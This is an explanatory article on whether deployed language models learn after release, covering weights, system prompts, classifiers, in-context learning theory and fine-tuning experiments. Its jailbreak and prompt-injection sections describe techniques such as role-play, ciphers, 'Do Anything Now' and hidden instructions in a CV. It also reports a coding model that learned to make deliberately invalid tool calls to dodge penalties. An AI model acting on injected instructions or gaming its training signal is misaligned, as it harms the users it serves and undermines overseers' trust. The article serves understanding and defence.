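# Do deployed language models learn after training, and how are jailbreaks discovered and patched?

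## How a language model is trained, released and changed, and what a jailbreak is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that companies have built around such models. People often ask whether a model goes on learning after its release from the people who talk to it. They also ask about jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model so that it gives help its developer meant it to refuse. They want to know how people find jailbreaks, how companies fix them, and whether the fixes last. A user who sees a jailbreak work one day and fail the next can easily conclude that the model has learned from its conversations. Something may well have changed, but usually the model has not learned in that way.

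### Weights and how training sets them

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the news site Transformer, gives the standard picture of a model as a vast web of connected units, in which each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Facts, grammar and programming skill end up spread across the same weights.

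A model that has only been pretrained will continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one, so developers train it further in a phase called post-training. For Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, and then post-training to make the model an assistant that follows Anthropic's written statement of values. Safety training is part of post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate sample answers and the developer adjusts the weights so that highly rated answers, including refusals of dangerous requests, become more likely. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the weights that produce safe behaviour are not separate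 from the weights that produce skill, so later training aimed at one can damage the other.

Developers save copies of the weights, called snapshots, during training, and the last one usually becomes the product. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sums up the process as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy.

A deployed model's weights stay fixed because the software that runs it only reads them. The computer multiplies numbers by the weights to produce each token, and no step measures an error or changes a weight. A company could run training alongside, but this would create several problems. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hostile users could teach the model whatever they liked, and even well-meaning users could weaken its refusals. The Oxford group imagines a coding assistant that updates on user satisfaction. Users who push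 back against a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so the model gradually learns to refuse less. Safety test results would also be out of date, because the model would have changed since it was tested.

A model does not update its weights merely because someone talks to it. Transformer notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job leaves its weights unchanged. The praise can still affect the next answer, because it is now part of the text the model reads before answering. Researchers call this kind of improvement in-context learning. It can be substantial, but a new conversation starts without it.

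### The path of one message

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the railway line near home is running again. The product always sends the model other text along with the question. It starts with the provider's system instructions (also called the system prompt), which set the assistant's manner and rules. It may add memories, such as the name of the user's town, which it keeps in a database outside the model and looks up when needed. It may also run a web search and paste in the railway company's page. Finally, it includes the earlier messages and the new question. All of this text is called the context, and the model processes it as one long sequence of tokens.

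Safety classifiers are systems, separate from the model, that look for dangerous content. In the simplest arrangement, one checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and another checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. If both allow the exchange, the user sees the answer.

Real products vary the arrangement. For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens all Fable 5.1 traffic with a probe, a lightweight detector that reads the model's internal signals while it works. Traffic that the probe flags goes to a second language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests in place of a refusal. A user whose request is blocked may therefore find the assistant suddenly less able because a different model, with different weights, is answering.

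Much of a product's behaviour seems to depend on things outside the weights. Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic also tested the effect of system instructions by giving the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the production classifiers. With no system instructions, 94.67% of the responses were harmless. With the instructions that the claude.ai website uses, 99.53% were. The failure rate fell roughly elevenfold with the same weights, while refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. The absolute figures deserve some caution because Anthropic graded strictly, counting as failures some answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. The strict grading affects the comparison between the two settings less.

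### What can change after release

Behaviour can change at each stage of the message's path, and the provider can make further changes that the user can't see.

| What changes | Does it touch the model's weights? | Who changes it | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in the current chat | No | The user | One conversation |
| Stored memories | No | The product, from earlier chats, or the user | One user |
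| Retrieved pages and files | No | Whoever writes or edits them | Every conversation that loads them |
| System instructions | No | The provider, or a business that builds on the model | Everyone on that product |
| Safety classifiers and their thresholds | No, though a classifier has weights of its own | The provider | Everyone, or everyone without special clearance |
| Access rules | No | The provider | Single accounts or whole groups |
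| Routing and sampling (how the software picks each token) | No, but a router can send the request to another model | The provider | Potentially everyone |
| A model name that moves to a new snapshot | Yes, different weights answer | The provider | Everyone who uses that name |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | Yes, in that customer's version | The customer | That customer's users |
| Regular retraining on user interactions | Yes | The provider | Everyone who gets the next snapshot |

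A model's name can refer to one fixed snapshot or to the newest version, and a developer who wants stable behaviour needs to know which. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* never to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and to release any new version under a new ID. This promise does not cover the router, the classifiers or the sampling. Anthropic says that if a previously stable model starts to behave differently, a change in one of these is the most likely cause.

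OpenAI offers both fixed and changing model names. A developer can lock in a snapshot, which keeps performance and behaviour consistent, according to OpenAI's *chat-latest*. The name "chat-latest" instead refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company moved this name to a new snapshot on August 6, October 7 and November 24. A program that called "chat-latest" before and after one of those dates got two different models, even if its own code hadn't changed.

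Repairs can have a similar effect. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a fault in image encoding that had impaired GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna since their release three days earlier, but it didn't change the models' names. A user who corrected a model's misreading of a screenshot on the 24th might have tried again on the 26th, got the right answer and concluded that the model had learned from the correction.

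Some safeguards are hard to classify as part of a model's weights or part of the system around them. At its launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a restriction on requests about building highly capable AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system could respond to such requests by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal signals or applying a small fine-tuned add-on, and it did not notify users. An add-on puts extra weights on top of a frozen model, so requests handled that way in effect went to a slightly different model. Users could hardly have told from the answers alone which method was in use. Anthropic later modified the restriction. By June 11, two days after the release, its *System Card* (2026) for the model included a note that an earlier edition had described the safeguard's initial version.

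The clearest exception to the frozen model is Composer, a coding model from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how they retrain it on its users' interactions. They collect billions of tokens of interactions with the current snapshot, convert users' reactions into a score, adjust all the weights to raise that score, test for regressions and release the result. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor had earlier retrained its code-completion model the same way, and had the data for the next step 1.5 to 2 hours after releasing a snapshot.

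This is learning from users in the full sense, and it can teach the model behaviour nobody intended. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as an invalid command to read a file. Training therefore never penalised these calls, and Composer learned to make them deliberately on tasks where it would probably fail, until the team began counting them as failures. Each Composer snapshot still stays fixed while it answers, so a user's correction can only affect a later snapshot, after being pooled with everyone else's.

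Most providers use a slower version of that route. Anthropic discloses that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted for training. A chat can therefore affect a future model's weights, but there is little reason to expect that model to recall the conversation.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Anthropic, in a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. These safeguards include classifiers, access rules and monitoring as well as the model's trained refusals, so a jailbreak of a current product often has to bypass several of them at once. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also specifies that the attacker is the system's main user.

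NIST sorts the manual techniques into two families. Some make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse, for example by asking it to play a character. Others exploit gaps in safety training by putting the request in a cipher or a rare language that the model learned in pretraining but that safety training barely covered.

A universal jailbreak works on many different prohibited requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the early example of "Do Anything Now", a passage of text from ChatGPT's first months that users could add to almost any forbidden question. A non-universal jailbreak works for one prompt or a few. The boundary between the two is not fully settled. Anthropic grades universality by how many distinct offensive tasks a technique unlocks, and gives a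 score of zero to a technique that works on only a single software flaw. When a company reports that testers found no universal jailbreak, the strength of that claim depends on the range of requests they tried.

Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, although people often swap the terms. In prompt injection, somebody hides hostile instructions in material that the model will read. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. The recruiter who runs the system is using it normally and is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. NIST calls the CV case indirect prompt injection. It reserves "direct prompt injection" for users who try to override the operator's instructions themselves, so that term overlaps with jailbreaking.

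The single run of tokens described above makes the CV trick possible. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and that the defences now under study try to add that distinction on top.

### What counts as a patch, and as a patch that holds

A patch is any change a provider makes to stop a known jailbreak. The provider may retrain the model, adjust a classifier, rewrite the system instructions or restrict who has access. The kind of change determines where the patch works. In testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes refused an explicit request and then gave closely related practical detail anyway. The claude.ai system instructions largely suppressed this behavior, but it remained in the model's weights, so businesses that call the model without those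 instructions can still encounter it.

People who say that a company has fixed a jailbreak may mean any of three quite different things.

Anyone with a saved copy of a jailbreak prompt can check whether it still works, which is why many informal reports rely on this test. But a failed prompt is weak evidence that the jailbreak has been patched. A filter that recognises only that exact text would block it, even if reworded versions still worked. Models pick their words partly at random, so a prompt can fail once and succeed on the next try. It can also stop working because the provider pointed the model's name to a new snapshot for unrelated reasons.

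An attacker can use any wording that works, so whether a reworded jailbreak succeeds matters more to them than whether the original does. CNAS recommends that a US government process for jailbreak reports reproduce each attack and its variants. Checking variants takes many attempts, and the result should be reported as a success rate, which depends on the testers' effort and skill.

**Does the underlying weakness remain?** No finite set of prompts can show that the weakness is gone. CNAS argues that it never disappears entirely, because models learn from examples what to answer and what to refuse, and although better examples sharpen that boundary, no model generalises perfectly. Some weaknesses are also hard to separate from abilities that customers want, such as reading unusual formats or taking on a role. Under Anthropic's proposed severity scale, assessors may raise a jailbreak's rating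 if it exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

Patching can help even when a weakness is permanent. CNAS holds that developers can harden their systems enough to make exploits very difficult. Testers can measure that difficulty by the hours, attempts and skill an exploit requires. NIST cautions that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerability at one moment, and that new attacks or further training can overturn the result.

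## Theory and experiments on learning within a conversation

A deployed model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but the text it reads can still change what it can do. OpenAI made this widely known with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The researchers gave GPT-3 each task purely as text, often with a few solved examples, and did no further training. Until then, getting a language model to do a new task well usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. GPT-3 sometimes came close to fine-tuned systems after reading only a handful. It struggled on some datasets, and on others its training on so much web text made the scores hard to interpret.

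When a model does well after reading five examples, it can still be hard to tell whether it learned something new from them or whether they only brought out something already in its weights.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep-learning theory, describes how a model learns within a conversation. The weights hold a general procedure that pretraining produced. The activations, temporary numbers the model computes as it reads, hold what it has extracted from the current prompt. The examples in a prompt therefore work like training data that lasts only as long as the prompt does. It is harder to say what the general procedure is, and researchers have given several answers.

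### Copying patterns

Current language models are transformers, networks that alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feedforward layers process each token separately. Each attention layer contains many heads. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each earlier token. It then adds up the earlier tokens' values, giving the most weight to tokens whose keys best match the query.

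Some attention heads repeat patterns from earlier in the context. Suppose a story introduces an Inspector Varga, and two pages later the word "Inspector" comes up again. Such a head finds the earlier "Inspector", picks up the token that followed it, and makes "Varga" more likely. Because these heads work from the context, they can complete a name that no training document contained. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls them induction heads and argues that they also play a major role in in-context learning more generally, in large models as well as tiny ones. They might help with a list of questions and answers, for example, because whatever followed the last similar question is a decent guide to what should follow this one.

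*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the role of induction heads fairly directly, by switching them off in small models that were learning to predict artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that the small models needed induction heads for this task, but the task rewards finding earlier repeats, which is what these heads do.

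*In-Context Algebra* (2025) tested transformers on problems whose symbols have no fixed meaning, so the models had to work out from the prompt what each symbol does. They still learned to copy, and they also learned a looser form of copying that reuses a known result when the same two symbols appear in the opposite order. Copying seems to explain part of how models learn within a conversation, but probably not all of it.

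### Working out which task is at hand

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the documents that models train on. A real document hangs together over long stretches, so a model that wants to predict its next word had better work out what sort of document it is. A prompt full of examples is an odd sort of document, but the same skill applies. The model infers the hidden concept that the examples share, and then continues accordingly. In symbols, with a sum over all the tasks the model considers possible:

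P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

A made-up example shows how this can look like learning. Suppose a prompt contains labelled film reviews, and the task could be either the ordinary one, where good reviews are labelled "positive", or a reversed one, where they are labelled "negative". Pretraining has left the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of the ordinary task, and labels follow the task's rule 90% of the time in either case. Each reversed example is then nine times as likely under the reversed task, so it divides the odds by nine. The odds fall to 11 to 1 after one such example and to about 1.2 to 1 after two. After three, the reversed task has a probability of about 88%, and the model will start reversing its labels.

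No weight has changed, and the reversed task must have had some probability at the start, because examples could not have raised it from zero. People who favour this account therefore often hesitate to call the process learning. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that a model can pick up a task efficiently from its prompt if its pretraining data is a mixture of hidden tasks. They concluded that the process is more about identifying a task than about learning it.

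The conclusion depends a good deal on that assumption about the data. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts and found that both transformers and an older type of network learned in context from it. Their models also reproduced some quirks of large ones, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples and cases where examples worsened performance. This shows the mechanism is possible, but web text is much messier than their dataset. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extended the Bayesian account to large models in practical settings.

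The Bayesian account is compatible with induction heads. It describes how a model's answers shift as evidence comes in, and induction heads could be part of the mechanism that produces the shift.

### Gradient descent inside the network

A more surprising proposal is that a transformer with frozen weights can run a training algorithm on the examples in its prompt. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* how a single attention layer could do this, using arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

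Take two examples, written as input and output: (1, 2) and (2, 4). The rule is to double the input, and the new input is 3, so the right answer is 6. Start with ordinary training. The model predicts w × x, with a single weight w that begins at 0, and the error to reduce is half the sum of the squared misses. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error, by the step size times the slope. The slope at w = 0 is

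(0 × 1 − 2) × 1 + (0 × 2 − 4) × 2 = −10

With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to 1.0. The prediction for an input of 3 is then 3.0, which is halfway to the right answer.

Now try it with attention and no training. Von Oswald and colleagues use linear attention, which leaves out the step that standard attention uses to turn its matches into proportions. Let the inputs serve as keys, the outputs as values and the new input as the query. The head multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, adds the results and scales them by 0.1:

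0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.0

The answer is the same, and it has to be, because both calculations multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. The weight of 1.0 never appears anywhere in the attention version. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples instead of summing it, so with two examples they would need a step size of 0.2 to get this result.)

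A second layer can take a second step of gradient descent. The first layer also subtracts the first step's predictions from the example outputs, reducing them from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The second layer then computes 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5 and adds it to the 3.0, giving 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent would also predict 4.5 after two steps, with a weight of 1.5.

This construction only shows that a transformer could work this way, because its keys, queries and values were chosen by hand. But training produced much the same solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, mostly with ten examples each. On 10,000 fresh problems, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of one step of gradient descent. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones gave the same error. When the inputs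 were larger than those the layer had trained on, its predictions went wrong in the same way as gradient descent's. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, but a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps matched them closely.

Still, these were small networks solving numerical problems, mostly without the standard form of attention. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that even for regression, transformers use a second-order method, which also takes into account the curvature of the error, rather than gradient descent. In the example above, the curvature is 1² + 2² = 5, and dividing the slope by it gives a step that takes the weight straight to 2 and the prediction to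 6.

There's also evidence that such networks may not be running a general algorithm. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes an experiment in which transformers trained to do least-squares regression in context failed when the prompts came from a different distribution, which a real least-squares procedure would have handled. The failures followed features of the training data, which looks more like memorisation. According to the same review, the theory isn't settled even for the simple kinds of problem where in-context learning is known to succeed.

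### Context as a temporary change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, take a more abstract approach that works for ordinary attention and any prompt. In a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to a feedforward network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix, *W*. The attention output is *a* when the model reads a token on its own and *a* + *d* when it reads the same token after some context. With the context, the network therefore computes *W*(*a* + *d*). What change to *W* would give the same result without the context?

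Many changes would. The smallest, measured by the squares of its entries, is

ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is its squared length. Single numbers make it easy to check. If W is 2, a is 3 and the context adds 1.5, the network computes 2 × 4.5 = 9. The formula gives ΔW = (2 × 1.5) × 3 / 9 = 1, and the altered weight of 3 times the original 3 is also 9. In a real model, ΔW is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-1 matrix. It is a very restricted kind of change, and it leaves the network's response alone for any input at right angles to a.

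The result requires only that the attention output without the context isn't zero and that the network begins with an ordinary layer of weights. Full transformers also carry each layer's input forward past the layer, so they need an additive correction at every layer. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version in a ten-layer transformer, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

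The computer never calculates ΔW, though, and the stored weights don't change. ΔW is also different for each token the model processes, so in general no single weight change exactly replaces a prompt. The equation holds even for a network with random weights reading gibberish, which nobody would call learning. Dherin and colleagues also show that the sequence of changes as tokens arrive has the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this follows from algebra alone.

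Their experiments are better evidence that the changes do something useful. They compared the implicit changes with real fine-tuning on the same regression examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways, and the two sets of changes pointed in closely aligned directions. In another experiment, they tried to turn a prompt into a single fixed change by fitting that change to up to 100 sample queries. In a one-layer model, the result worked approximately on queries that weren't used in the fitting. If this worked at scale, it would make a conversation's effects permanent, which would be a form of continual learning.

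### How well it works in practice

If in-context learning is real learning, it should work on tasks that are new to the model. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tests this against a mathematical definition of learning that goes back to computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Under this definition, a learner that sees examples from one source has learned the task if, with high probability, it can keep its error below a fixed bound on examples from other sources too. The definition doesn't require the learner to store anything permanently, so a model with frozen weights can qualify.

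De Wynter gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 nine tasks, which included deciding whether a string of digits had an even number of zeros and checking whether a list of moves led out of a maze. Small programs generated the data, using as little natural language as possible to keep the models from relying on prior knowledge. De Wynter also mislabelled 5% of the entries, so a model that had learned the task could score at most 95%. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and the test data differed from these examples by increasing amounts. Each model made 1.89 million predictions.

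More examples helped, and average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 of them, far more than the handful GPT-3 was known for using. In one maze task, models given no instructions averaged 9% with two examples and 77% with a hundred. The 9% is below the 50% that guessing would get on a yes-or-no task because de Wynter counted badly formatted answers as wrong, and with only two examples the models often got the format wrong. Part of what they learned from the additional examples was probably how to format their answers.

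The best average was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string, but only 61% for checking whether one string was the reverse of another. On the one task that required a sum rather than a yes or no, the best average was 16%, and more examples hardly helped. Much older methods, such as decision trees, beat the models' average in half the tasks. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models did about as well as before once they had enough examples, so they were clearly using the examples.

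The models' gains from the examples did not transfer very well. Accuracy fell as the test data became less like the examples. On average, it fell more than three times as fast with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out its steps, as with examples alone. The figures varied a lot between tasks and models. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it. The study left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps by default. De Wynter expects them to do better but remain brittle.

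More recent tests partly support this. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long contexts full of information that couldn't have been in the models' pretraining data, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone fleet. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks based on these contexts. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them, and the average was 17.2%. Tasks that required working out a rule from data were harder than tasks that required applying one. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

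Those scores understate how much the models got right, because a model had to meet every requirement of a task to solve it, and tasks had 16.6 requirements on average. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. The models are also old by now, as all ten came out before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5. The pattern of mistakes seems more likely to last. More than half of GPT-5.1's failures involved ignoring part of the context, and more than 60% involved misusing part of it (a single answer could do both).

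*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements in these tasks to the task or its context, so the information was available to the models. It also tested twelve methods for helping models with the material and found only limited gains over giving the model the whole text.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) examined why a model might fail to use what it has read. They placed ordinary words on the squares of an invisible grid and showed models long walks from one neighbouring word to the next. In open-weight models, whose internal signals researchers can inspect, the signals for the words came to mirror the layout of the grid. The models could also continue a walk, but they did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word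 in their reply. They also did poorly when they had to learn a rule such as "two squares down" from a few examples and apply it to a new word.

The same models did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did fairly well with words arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. So a model can pick up the structure of what it reads without being able to use it.

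Adding examples can even lower accuracy. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted images into four categories with 88% accuracy. With a few labelled examples in the prompt, its accuracy fell to 12%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Yet the same model did learn the categories from the prompt when the researchers gave them arbitrary labels. Three other commercial models didn't show this drop, so the problem seems specific to certain models.

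Adding more examples can also stop helping. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found, using artificial languages, that two small models that can read 128,000 tokens stopped improving well before that limit and began to get worse near it.

*CL-bench Life* (2026) tested models on messier, everyday material. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave too much weight to the bad moments in a long exchange between a landlord and a tenant, and missed later signs that things had improved. Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble telling whether someone had changed their mind or was only adding detail. Such mistakes matter to anyone who expects a chatbot to learn from corrections, because it has to recognize that a correction revises what came before.

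### Why the effect ends, and how products make it last

In-context learning ends with the conversation because the activations computed from its text don't affect the next conversation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to long-term memory loss and notes that the software has to add earlier results to the new prompt to carry information from one call to the next.

Memory features do essentially that, and the model reads each saved line as if for the first time. Agents, models that work through long tasks using tools, can write such notes for themselves. A coding agent might discover that a project's tests fail unless a database is running and record this in a notes file, which its software loads at the start of the next session. The agent then avoids the mistake, so it appears to its user to have learned from experience.

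In a sense the agent has learned, but what it learned is stored in the file. Someone can read, correct or delete the note, which nobody can easily do with a fact spread across billions of weights. The note also survives a change of model, because a new snapshot can read it as well as the old one could. But a wrong note will keep misleading the agent until somebody fixes it. And because a saved note is only more context, the model can ignore or misapply it, as the models in CL-bench did with their manuals.

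The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. Many examples of compliance in a long context can weaken a model's trained refusals by making it more likely to comply again. But after the conversation ends, the model is no more likely to comply with the next user and no better at recognising the jailbreak, unless some of the text is saved to a memory or the provider changes the system.

### Is it learning?

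*Illusion or Algorithm?* describes a split between researchers who think in-context learning comes from memorising vast amounts of data and others who think it reflects a real algorithm that develops during training. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "learning" should mean.

The sceptics' best early evidence came from work by Min and colleagues in 2022. As Dherin and colleagues describe it in reviewing the dispute, replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones hardly lowered performance. If wrong answers work nearly as well as right ones, the model can't be learning much from the answers, which seem to act more as a cue for something it can already do. This fits the Bayesian account and Wies and colleagues' conclusion that the model is mostly identifying a task.

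Later results make that hard to accept as the whole explanation. The same review describes a study by Wei and colleagues, who found that larger models do start to follow switched labels. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaced words in the prompt using a substitution cipher, which a model could work out to do better, and compared this with scrambled text that had no consistent code. The models did slightly better with the real cipher, across all four datasets and all six models. In CL-bench, a model without the context solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. The material included the laws of a country that an expert had just made up, and it's difficult to see how a model could retrieve those.

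A defender of the sceptical view could correctly reply that the model retrieves the skill of applying laws and only reads the laws themselves. Dou and colleagues say much the same, describing the knowledge as new and the reasoning as the model's own. But a law student also arrives able to read and reason, and we don't usually conclude that the student learns nothing from the textbook.

De Wynter objects instead that what the models pick up is too fragile when the data changes. The evidence for fragility is good, but how much it counts against calling this learning depends on the definition. De Wynter requires good performance on data from new sources, whereas the usual textbook form of Valiant's definition tests a learner on data from the same source as its examples. Many fine-tuned models, whose weights have changed, would also fail the stricter test.

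When people ask whether a chatbot learns from them, most probably mean whether it learns permanently. The sceptics are right that the model on its own carries nothing from one conversation into the next. "Learning" still seems a fair word for what can happen within a conversation, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the learning lasts.

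## Experiments on changing a model's weights after release

Making a lasting change to a model requires altering its weights, and the usual way to do that after release is fine-tuning. Experiments show that a fine-tuned model usually learns what the new examples teach, but that it can also change in unwanted ways. These results help explain why most providers don't let their models learn directly from everyone who talks to them.

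### How fine-tuning works

A customer first collects examples of the answers they want. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that each example in OpenAI's fine-tuning service at the time contained a system instruction, a user's message and the target answer.

The training software feeds the instruction and the message to the model, then checks the probability the model gives to each token of the target answer. The error for a token is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave the right token a 10% chance, the error is about 2.3, and at 50% it is about 0.7. The software then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, as in pretraining, and moves to the next batch. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

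Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory and leaves the customer with a complete second model. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. Suppose one weight matrix *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter consists of two thin matrices, *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as *W*, so the model can use

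W′ = W + BA

Training changes only *B* and *A*, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. A rank-16 adapter is the sum of sixteen rank-1 changes like the one Dherin and colleagues derived for a prompt, except that the computer actually stores the adapter and applies it to every token. The owner can keep the adapter separate or merge it permanently by adding *BA* to *W*.

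Customers who fine-tune a model through a commercial service have limited control over the process. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, they uploaded their examples and chose the number of epochs, the only setting OpenAI let them change. OpenAI did the training and gave them access to the resulting model, but not its weights. Other customers went on using the original model. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) report that a fine-tuning job on a closed commercial model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. By then OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service were screening customers' training data for harmful content.

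### Adding facts

Fine-tuning is not a very good way to bring a model up to date. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on, using Google's PaLM 2. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked it each one with ten different sets of worked examples, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right, even when they sampled many answers. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts.

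The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about facts it already had. As it learned them, it began to get other things wrong. One version was trained only on unknown facts. Early in training, it correctly answered 95.6% of separate test questions whose answers the original model had reliably known. After 50 epochs, by which time it had memorised the whole training set, it answered 55.8%. A model trained for just as long on facts that the original had known less reliably still scored 97.5%. Across all the versions, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping early avoided most of the damage because the model had learned few of the new facts by then.

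Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model is trained on new examples. Training measures error only on those examples, so nothing in the calculation prevents changes to weights that the old abilities also depend on.

*Stick to What You Know* reproduced the basic effect in 2026. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues looked for the cause. They trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts left out of the training set peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%, while the model learned about 95% of the unknown facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy on the left-out facts stayed near 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

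The forgetting seems to come from interference between similar things, and a shortage of space in the model can't explain it. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented facts about places. When the places had realistic names, forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts. A model that had learned that the fictional city of Bergadena is in Greece might start making mistakes about Milan. When the names were random strings of characters, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts.

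The most effective remedy tested was self-distillation, which keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalizes the new version when its token probabilities drift from the copy's. This cut the drop in performance on old facts from about 15 percentage points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. A low-rank adapter didn't help much. Freezing everything except the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model then learned only 1% of the new ones.

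A deployed model that kept learning would have a harder task, because new facts would arrive one after another. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) simulated this by teaching twenty invented facts in sequence to Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

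By the end, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when the training data just repeated each fact, but 46% when the data put each fact in 24 different ways, including questions and consequences. The original model got 91% when the relevant fact was in its prompt, though under more lenient grading. So for a small number of facts, putting a note in the context still works much better than changing the weights.

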